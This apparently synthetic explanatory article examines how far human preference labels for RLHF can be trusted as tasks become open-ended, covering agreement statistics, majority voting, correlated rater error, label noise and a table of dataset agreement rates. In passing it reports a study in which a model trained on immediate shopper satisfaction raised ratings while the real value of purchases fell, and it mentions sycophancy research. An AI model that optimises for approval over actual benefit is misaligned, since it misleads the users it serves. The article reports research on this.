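# How the reliability of human feedback changes as tasks become open-ended

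## Human feedback, open-ended tasks and measures of agreement

In artificial intelligence, human feedback is people's judgments of the output of AI models, which developers use to train or compare those models. Most often, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Such feedback is reliable to the extent that independent or repeated judgments of the same answers match, and this varies with the request. Two people will nearly always agree when they check a sum, but they will often disagree about which of two short stories is better, and it is then far from obvious that either is mistaken.

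It is easy to confuse whether raters (the people who judge, both crowdworkers and experts) agree with whether they are right and whether a single right answer exists. Raters can agree and all be wrong. They can also disagree about a question that has a right answer, or disagree because they have different preferences, in which case the disagreement is accurate information about those preferences.

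### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training on such judgments. A rater sees one prompt and two answers and says which is better. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, describes the common scales: a five-point one that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point one with no tie, which forces a choice. Developers then usually discard how strong the preference was, so strong and slight preferences are recorded the same way. They keep only a preference pair, which is the two answers with a label marking the one the rater preferred.

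The next step turns labels into scores. A reward model is a second model, trained on the labels, that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is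 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%.

Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the preference pairs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used both methods in the same set of experiments in *RLHS*.

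As Lambert points out, the winning answer is only better than its rival, and both may be wrong. The formula also places all answers on a single scale, so it cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists this among several ways real preferences depart from the theory. They also drift over time, depend on framing, and reduce honesty, tone, length and taste to a single number. The formula also has no term for who the rater is. Ten people who split six to four because they want different things produce the same data as ten people who split that way because they cannot tell the answers apart and guess.

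Preference data remain in use, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists them among the text used during reinforcement learning. AI models now supply many of the labels, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

Developers need human feedback less when a program can check the answer. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in reinforcement learning to tasks with reliable checkers, above all mathematics and code. Where there is no checker, developers use human preferences instead. Lambert's example is a comparison of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different model. Relying on these comparisons assumes that people can recognise the better of two answers even when they couldn't write it themselves. That is plausible for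 an eight-line poem, but less so as answers become longer or more specialised.

### What makes a task open-ended

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no agreed procedure for checking which is best. This definition is broad, and the tasks it covers are difficult for raters because of several properties that need not occur together. Four requests to a language model can be used to compare these properties: add up a column of figures, write a factual paragraph about a war, write a short story, and draft a research plan.

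| | Sum | Factual paragraph | Short story | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | Yes, by recalculation | Claim by claim, except for emphasis | No | Partly, by doing the research |
| Acceptable answers | One | Many | Very many | Many |
| Length | One number | A few sentences | Pages | Pages |
| Unstated criteria | None | What to include, and for whom | Nearly all of them | Budget, risk, what counts as important |
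| Expertise | Arithmetic | Sources and some background | None to have a view | Years in the field |
| When quality shows | At once | On looking things up | On reading | Months later |

How easily an answer can be checked depends more on its particular claims than on the task as a whole. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of when models give in to a user who pushes a wrong answer, makes this point about the effort of verification. Looking up a fact can show that it is wrong, and substituting a solution into one equation can show that it does not solve the system. Open questions have no equivalent check. In a factual paragraph about a war, the dates are easy to verify, but the sentence about the war's main cause may not be.

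A task can have many acceptable answers and still be checkable. Thousands of programs can meet one specification, and a test suite can still separate them from those that don't. In ordinary use, most requests have many acceptable answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, filtered real queries to GPT-4 and had another model sort them by whether they allowed one valid response or several. The model classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed, or roughly three to one. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the sample held only short English queries and a model did the sorting. Nearly a quarter of the open-ended queries asked for an explanation of a concept, where a rater can check the facts but not the choice of what to say.

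Criteria that the request leaves out do some of the damage, and they are of two kinds. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the split as

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

where R* is the share of the uncertainty about the target output that the prompt itself resolves. The term δ_r stands for missing context that somebody could supply, such as a user's preferred style or a fact in a database. The term δ_u stands for context with no fixed value, because it depends on the reader's taste or the cultural moment. For arithmetic both terms are zero. For a factual question only δ_r is above zero, and for creative writing δ_u is above zero too and no amount of extra instruction removes it. Majumdar's subject is the limit on what models can achieve, but the split carries over to raters. Two people who disagree about a paragraph because neither knows whether it is for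 schoolchildren will converge once someone tells them. Two people who disagree about a sad ending may have nothing left to learn.

Longer answers make human feedback less reliable because raters have more chances to make a mistake. If a rater judges each factual claim correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, they will judge all ten claims in a paragraph correctly only about 60% of the time. Long answers can also be good in some respects and bad in others. If one plan has a sound method but a vague budget, and another has a clear budget but a flawed method, two raters who notice the same faults can still disagree about which plan is better because they weigh those faults differently.

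Judging a research plan takes expertise, and the results that test the judgment come only later. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas in language-model research, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI agent, without telling them which were which. Each researcher spent about 103 hours on average. Expert reviewers had scored the ideas on paper, and a panel recruited from a similar population scored the finished projects on the same ten-point scales. The AI's ideas had led on paper on all four scales that both panels used, but they fell by more than the human ideas on every one after execution. Their mean score for effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while that of the human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78. The final order reversed, though with 43 projects the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant.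 The larger drop is the firmer finding, and it shows that qualified reviewers, reading carefully, had overrated the AI's proposals, which became clear only after the projects were carried out.

Delayed consequences matter for everyday requests too. A shopper may rate a chatbot's advice highly and regret the purchase a week later. Liang and colleagues trained a model on ratings given immediately after simulated shopping conversations. Satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell. A language model played the shoppers, so the experiment shows that this effect can occur but not how strong it would be with people.

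### Crisp or fuzzy, easy or hard to supervise

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute on using AI agents for safety research, uses two distinctions that cut across this list. The first, borrowed from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, is between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer; proving a theorem is an example. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

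Their second distinction is between tasks that are easy to supervise, because people judge the output well, and tasks that are hard to supervise, because human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. This distinction is independent of the first. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can write down a complete rule for which sets of pixels show a bus, but almost anyone can do it at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues also class writing as a fuzzy task on which people give a reliable training signal. They assert this without measuring it, and it is one of the paper's more doubtful claims, at least for stories on which readers' tastes differ. The research plan is the clearest case of a task that is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

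*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "fuzzy" differently. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal was met. The bus picture would hardly count as fuzzy under that definition.

The definition of a crisp task includes expert agreement, so it is circular to observe that experts agree on crisp tasks. Defining crisp tasks by how many answers are acceptable and whether a procedure exists for checking them avoids this problem and allows agreement to be measured separately.

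Measuring agreement is not enough when tasks are hard to supervise, because raters may tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves supposedly travelled through. A survey of those physicists would have found excellent agreement. Adding more raters does not remove a shared error of this kind.

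### Reliability, validity and the statistics

Statisticians distinguish reliability, the consistency of judgments, from validity, the degree to which judgments measure what they are meant to measure. Raters told to prefer the longer answer would give almost perfectly reliable judgments with almost no validity. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement statistics, that low agreement may come from an ambiguous item rather than careless raters. All the statistics below measure only reliability.

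**Raw agreement** is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose between answer A and answer B will agree about half the time.

**Cohen's kappa** removes the part that chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels independently at their usual rates. P_e is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two raters' rates for that label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

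If both raters choose A half the time, the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Raw agreement of 63% then gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.26, about a quarter of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement, and raw agreement of 94% gives 0.88. Preference pairs tend to be balanced in this way if developers shuffle which answer appears first, since neither position should then win more often. If raters can also choose a tie, and they use all three labels equally, P_e drops to one third and the same 63% gives a kappa of 0.44.

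**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to more than two raters, provided that each item has the same number of ratings. It measures agreement by counting pairs of raters who agree. If five raters split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so the item contributes 60% agreement even though 80% of the raters chose the same label. For graded scales, **weighted kappa** gives partial credit for near misses, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

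**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement to expect by chance. It works for any number of raters and tolerates gaps, which suits crowdwork, where few people label everything. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so the same ratings can yield different alphas.

For scores on a continuous scale, the appropriate measure is the **intraclass correlation coefficient** (ICC), the proportion of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. The ICC has several versions, and its value depends heavily on the version used. Versions that measure absolute agreement count a consistently harsh rater as a disagreement, while versions that measure consistency ignore the harshness. The ICC can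 also describe either a single rater or the average of a panel. If a single rater's ICC is 0.30, the average of five such raters has an ICC of 0.68, so a reader who compares a panel figure from one study with a single-rater figure from another will see an improvement that does not exist.

The ICC also depends on how much the essays in a batch differ in quality. If real quality has a variance of 4 across the essays and rating error has a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.80. If the same raters, with the same error variance, score a batch whose real quality has a variance of 1, the ICC falls to 0.50.

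Verbal grades such as "moderate" or "substantial" often accompany these coefficients. James notes that the cut-offs for these grades are not universally accepted and that values from different statistics are not always comparable.

### Lopsided labels

Kappa is a poor measure of agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides a clear example. The benchmark tests whether an AI assistant can tell when to use a user's remembered preference in an answer and when circumstances call for ignoring it. Two raters independently checked a sample of the material.

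| Question put to the raters | Judgments | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Do the two situations form a controlled pair? | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

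In the third row, one rater accepted 397 of the 400 requests and the other accepted 394. They never rejected the same request, so they disagreed on nine requests and agreed on 391, or 97.75%. Two raters with those acceptance rates would agree by chance on 0.9925 × 0.985 + 0.0075 × 0.015 of the requests, or 97.77%. Observed agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is −0.010. The first row has similar raw agreement but a kappa of 0.985, because its answers divided about evenly between yes and no. In the second row, both raters said yes every time, so expected agreement was 100% and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero.

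Kappa is very unstable here. If the first rater's three rejections had been among the second rater's six, the label shares would not have changed. Raw agreement would have risen by 1.5 percentage points, to 99.25%, but kappa would have jumped to 0.66. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated extraction from court decisions, reports a similar case. Its raters gave identical scores for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11.

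Kappa is informative here. The two raters in *PairPref* agreed that most requests were fine, but each of the nine rejected requests was rejected by only one of them. If the check was meant to find bad requests, the data give no evidence that the raters could do so consistently, and the raw agreement of 97.75% does not show this.

One common response is to add **Gwet's AC1**, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label is much more common than the others. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people report on social media, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for this reason, after kappa fell to 0.000 on some of its labels. For the third row of the table, AC1 would be about 0.98. This reflects how often the raters matched more fairly than kappa does, but it gives no more information about the exceptions, so the counts for each label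 are useful whichever coefficient a study reports.

The last row of the table shows that measured agreement also depends on the unit of comparison. Two raters judged whether each of four candidate replies to a situation was acceptable. They agreed on 87.72% of the individual verdicts, but picked exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations.

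## What an agreement rate implies in theory

Two raters agree either because both are right or because both are wrong. Suppose that one of two answers really is better, that each rater picks it with probability p, and that the raters make their mistakes independently. They then agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)²

For raters who do better than chance, this gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. Raw agreement of 63% implies that each rater is right about 75.5% of the time, and agreement of 94% implies about 97%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because a mistake by just one rater makes them disagree.

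The calculation has to assume that raters do better than chance, because raters who are right only 24.5% of the time would also agree on 63% of pairs. It also assumes that the raters are equally accurate, but an expert who is right 95% of the time and a novice who is right 64% of the time would agree on 63% of pairs too.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If raters tend to go wrong on the same pairs, they agree more often than independent raters of the same accuracy would. Suppose the better answer is obvious on 26% of pairs and everyone guesses on the rest. Agreement is 26% plus half of 74%, which is again 63%, but each rater is now right only 63% of the time. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proved that when raters' correct judgments are positively correlated, the average accuracy of a large panel cannot exceed the square root of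 its agreement rate, which is 79% for agreement of 63%. With only two labels and equally accurate raters, the limit falls to 75.5%, so that figure is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate.

### Majority votes

A majority of three is right if at least two raters are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.755 that is about 85%, and a majority of five is right about 90% of the time. It takes a majority vote of eleven such raters to match the 97% accuracy of one rater from the group with 94% agreement. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves the general result, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, that the majority's accuracy keeps rising towards certainty as voters join if they vote independently and each does better than chance.

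Not all majorities are equally good evidence. According to a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If each rater is right 75.5% of the time, a unanimous vote of three is right 97% of the time. A two-to-one vote is right only 75.5% of the time, the same as a single rater, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. The three raters split two to one on more than half of all pairs. A dataset that records only the winning label therefore mixes some very reliable labels with many that are no more reliable than a single rater's.

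### Three explanations of the same figure

Agreement of about 63% can arise in at least three ways.

- **Careless raters.** One answer is clearly better, but each rater reads properly only 51% of the time and guesses otherwise. Each is right on 51% of pairs plus half of the remaining 49%, or 75.5%.
- **Nearly equal answers.** The raters are careful, but the answers are so close that small variations in judgment decide the choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.13 points between the two scores gives the better answer a 75.5% chance.
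- **Settled taste.** Three quarters of people firmly prefer A and one quarter firmly prefer B. Two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, and nobody has made a mistake.

Depending on the case, a developer would want to get raters to pay more attention, accept either answer, or serve both groups. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous forced choices can show which response is appropriate, because they reveal only the overall lean towards A or B.

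Asking the same person twice and adding a "no preference" option to the form would provide the missing information.

| | Careless raters | Nearly equal answers | Settled taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different raters agree | 63% | 63% | 62.5% |
| One rater, asked twice, agrees with themselves | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| Use of a "no preference" option | Rare | Common | Rare |
| What a very large vote finds | The better answer | The slightly better answer | The larger group's taste |

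The second row assumes that raters judge afresh each time, without remembering their first choice. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between how often different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with themselves exactly measures the lasting part of the disagreement. This gap is 37.5 percentage points in the last column and zero in the other two.

Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions with different methods. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a large class of standard estimators cannot determine from anonymous data how much people's preferences vary, but that two labels known to come from the same person are enough. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the population's average preference, which choices alone do not determine. This result assumes a standard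 model of decision-making in which people make easy choices quickly.

The type of task gives a first indication of why people disagree. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat disagreement as noise when people count how often a name occurs in a document, and as information when they judge whether a remark is sexist, since that judgment draws on their own experience and beliefs. They add that people make careless mistakes on subjective tasks too, so a low agreement rate on such a task doesn't prove that all the disagreement is a matter of taste.

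### Easy pairs and close pairs

A developer can raise the agreement rate without changing the raters, by pairing answers that differ more in quality. The Bradley-Terry model gives the size of the effect.

| Gap between the two scores | Chance of choosing the better answer | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Real data follow the same pattern. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites figures from a 2020 OpenAI project in which people compared summaries of online posts. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries were varied samples from the same trained model, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a human. The task and the kind of rater were the same in both cases, so two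 datasets with different agreement rates may differ only in how their makers chose the pairs.

Across that whole dataset, agreement was 72%, and it rose to 77% when the most common label from three raters was used. If errors are independent, 72% agreement implies that a majority of three should match a fourth rater 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. If raters had disagreed only on pairs where everyone was guessing, voting would not have raised agreement. So on at least some of the disputed pairs, raters were responding to something they shared, which could as easily have been a common taste as a sense of quality.

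However, easy pairs may teach a reward model less. If two answers are three points apart, raters nearly always choose the better one, and they would do the same at six points, so the label gives little information about the size of the gap. Statisticians measure this information as P(1 − P), where P is the chance of choosing the better answer. It is 0.25 for equal answers and 0.045 for answers three points apart, so a label on the easy pair carries less than a fifth as much information. Easy pairs also allow a model to succeed with crude cues. If the worse summary is always ungrammatical, a reward model can learn to check only grammar.

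Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on new comparisons, ahead of the one trained on the pairs with the highest agreement. The model trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The last result makes sense in theory, because a single label on a very close pair is almost a coin toss, and it takes many votes to establish which summary most people prefer.

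The mixed set improved the reward model on some qualities but not all. Its rank correlation with expert ratings was higher than the high-agreement model's for coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51). For factual consistency, the high-agreement model correlated much better with the ratings, at 0.75 against 0.35. This was one small study of summaries, so the result may not generalise, but it suggests that selecting data for agreement changes which qualities a reward model learns.

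Stricter definitions can also raise agreement while lowering validity. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who defined television violence so strictly that their raters agreed well, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Averaging scores, and errors that do not average out

When raters give scores and a developer takes the mean, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the improvement. If one rater has reliability r, the mean of k raters has reliability

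R_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.2, the average of ten raters has a reliability of about 0.71. A reliability of 0.2 means that for every unit of variance due to real differences between the answers, there are four units of error variance. Averaging ten ratings with independent errors reduces the four units to 0.4, and 1 / 1.4 is about 0.71. Reaching 0.9 would take 36 raters.

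Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the prediction on a well-known list of 353 word pairs. They collected two new sets of ratings, and in each set thirteen people scored the similarity of each pair. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574, and the thirteen-person means had a reliability of 0.940, compared with the 0.946 that the formula predicts. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes between categories, the form most preference data take.

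The formula counts everything that raters have in common as a real difference between the answers. Suppose that 10% of the variance in one rater's scores reflects quality, 10% reflects a shared preference for long answers, and 80% is individual error. The reliability of one rater is still 0.2 and that of ten is still 0.71, but quality accounts for only 36% of the variance in the ten raters' mean score. As more raters are added, reliability approaches 1, but the share due to quality approaches only one half.

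Shared error limits the accuracy of majority votes in a similar way. If raters are right 77% of the time on four pairs out of five, and 30% of the time on the fifth, where the worse answer is more fluent, their overall agreement is 63%, exactly as in the simple model. But a larger panel cannot be right on more than 80% of pairs. On the pairs where the worse answer is more fluent, adding raters lowers accuracy, from 30% for one rater to 16% for a majority of five. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that, as voters are added without limit, the majority is wrong on exactly those cases where the shared influence has pushed individual accuracy below one half.

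A common summary of this dependence is the effective number of raters,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two raters. However many raters there are, n_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a panel of a thousand is worth about ten independent raters. The formula describes how far the share of votes varies by chance, and does not directly give the accuracy of the majority.

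The clearest measurements come from LLM judges, language models that developers use in place of human raters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten LLM judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another and found them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time.

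Kohli also gives effective numbers for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, so people's errors were correlated too. But the reference answer was the majority label of 100 people, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. Measuring shared error properly requires answers established by some means other than asking more raters.

### What random and systematic errors cost in training

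Training a reward model pools the labels on many different pairs, so it can average out some errors even when each pair has only one label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the classic result, due to Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose that a random process flips each correct label with probability e, below one half and the same for every item. A model whose true error rate is R will then disagree with the noisy labels at the rate

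e + (1 − 2e)·R

The better of two reward models still disagrees with the labels less often, so their ranking doesn't change, but the gap between them shrinks. With e = 0.245, models that are wrong on 10% and 20% of pairs disagree with the labels on 29.6% and 34.7%, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5.1.

Random variation in a measured rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a gap shrunk to 1 − 2e of its original size. The multiplier is 3.8 at e = 0.245, 25 at e = 0.4 and 100 at e = 0.45. If the labels are balanced and the errors independent, (1 − 2e)² equals Cohen's kappa, so the multiplier is one divided by kappa. At 94% agreement, kappa is 0.88 and the developer needs only 14% more labels.

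Collecting several votes on fewer pairs does not avoid the need for extra labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares single labels on many items with majority votes on fewer, and finds the same factor in both, with voting slightly worse. For preference training, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives an error bound that grows as 1/(1 − 2e) and falls with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping that bound fixed therefore requires the number of labels to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is the same factor again. The bound applies to a simplified class of models and a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate.

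Without that correction, even random flips bias the learned strength of preferences. *ROPO* (2024) shows that standard DPO then learns a probability of P + (1 − 2P)·e instead of the true P, where e is the flip rate. If e is 0.245, a preference that 90% of people hold looks like one that 70% hold, and more labels only make the 70% more precise. DPO still ranks the two answers in the correct order.

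Because of this averaging, a trained model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, as Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. If two raters are each right on 75.5% of pairs, they agree with each other on only 63%, but a reward model that was always right would agree with each of them on 75.5%.

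Systematic error is different from random error because the labels favour the wrong answer on some identifiable kind of pair. If most raters prefer a fluent falsehood to an awkward truth, the model that best fits the labels will prefer it too, and extra labels will reinforce the error instead of correcting it. Diochnos gives the extreme case, in which an adversary can corrupt both the items and their labels. Once the adversary controls about 9% of the data, no method can guarantee an error rate below 10%. Raters' mistakes will seldom be so well placed, but a small amount of systematic error can evidently do damage that a much larger amount of random error cannot. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the inconsistency of real raters is at least partly systematic.

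### Pooling raters who want different things

Most of the pairs discussed so far have had a better answer for raters to find. If raters instead differ in taste, training still produces a single ranking, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which one in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here equals the average probability that an answer beats another from the set. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score.

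Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest average win rate and receives the highest score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual total, so B's unanimous wins over C raise its score and, with it, its predicted win rate against A. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

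B may be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. It is more troubling that the result depends on C. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher, even with every rater's opinion of the two unchanged. The 60% who prefer A also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

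Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain twenty, the average user gains 3.2 units, but the answer that includes it loses 80% of its comparisons. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Recovery is possible in special cases, such as when the variation between raters is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer.

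Hidden context can come from raters' instructions as well as their tastes. In one public dataset, some raters were told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the reward model had no access to the instruction. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The conflict arose when the developers combined the labels, and each group of raters may have followed its instructions perfectly.

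## Agreement rates across published datasets

The widest set of comparable agreement figures comes from *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which measured human agreement to test whether LLM judges could replace human raters. They used 300 items from each of 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They repeatedly drew three human labels per item, computed Krippendorff's alpha and averaged the results.

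Papers on preference training more often report raw agreement. Three describe OpenAI's early experiments: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced the model InstructGPT. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker et al., 2025) and *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) present new labels for a public Anthropic dataset of chatbot replies. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu et al., 2023) introduces LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better.

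The table runs roughly from checkable tasks to matters of taste. Rows that name only a dataset give Omar and colleagues' figures.

| Dataset or source | What raters judge | Raters per item | Options and ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Object in a photo | 30 | 10 classes | α 0.88 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | Quality of an image caption | 3 | 4-point scale | α 0.87 |
| Zeng and colleagues (LLMBar) | Which answer follows the instruction | 2 | A or B, no tie | 94% |
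| CEBaB | Star rating of a restaurant | 3–4 | 5-point scale | α 0.72 |
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 3 labels | α 0.28 |
| FER+ | Facial expression | 10 | 8 labels | α 0.51 |
| ConvAbuse | Severity of abuse | 3–8 | 5-point scale | α 0.72 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | Severity of hate speech | 4–815 | 3-point scale | α 0.53 |
| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness in a post | 3 | 5-point scale | α 0.90 |
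| EPIC | Irony | 5–8 | 2 labels | α 0.20 |
| DICES-350 | Safety of a chatbot conversation | 123 | 3-point scale | α 0.20 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 3 | 5-point scale | α 0.60 |
| 10k-Prompts | Quality of a prompt | 3–5 | 5-point scale | α 0.37 |
| Scruples | Right and wrong in an anecdote | 30 | 5 labels | α 0.38 |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness | 3 | 7-point scale | α 0.31 |
| SOMOS | Quality of synthetic speech | 16–27 | 5-point scale | α 0.05 |
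| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four summaries | 1 researcher, 1 paid rater | 4 options | 38% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Pairs of paid raters | Indifferent answers left out | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Order of several answers | Pairs of paid raters | Ranking | 72.6% |
| De Langis and colleagues | More helpful of two replies | 3 | A or B, no tie | α 0.25 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Better of two replies | 2 | A, B or no preference | 59%, κ 0.40 |
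| MultiPref | Better of two replies, and by how much | 4 | 5-point scale | α 0.28 |
| Vibe-Arena | Better of two web pages | 15 | A or B, no tie | α 0.12 |
| T2I-DPO | Better of two generated images | 8 | A or B, no tie | α 0.12 |
| T2V-Preference | Better of two generated videos | 74–90 | A or B, no tie | α 0.04 |
| TTS-Preference | More natural of two synthetic voices | 15 | A or B, no tie | α 0.01 |

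Agreement falls from top to bottom, but very unevenly. Among the 20 datasets with a common method, the median alpha is 0.12 for the five in which raters compared generated outputs and 0.51 for the other fifteen. If raters use two labels equally often, an alpha of 0.12 corresponds to 56% raw agreement, and the 0.01 for synthetic voices corresponds to 50.5%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

CIFAR-10H comes with official labels, so it also shows how often its raters were right. The average rater matched the official label on 94% of images. If two such raters made errors independently, both would be right on 88% of images, which is close to the raw agreement of about 89% that the alpha of 0.88 implies.

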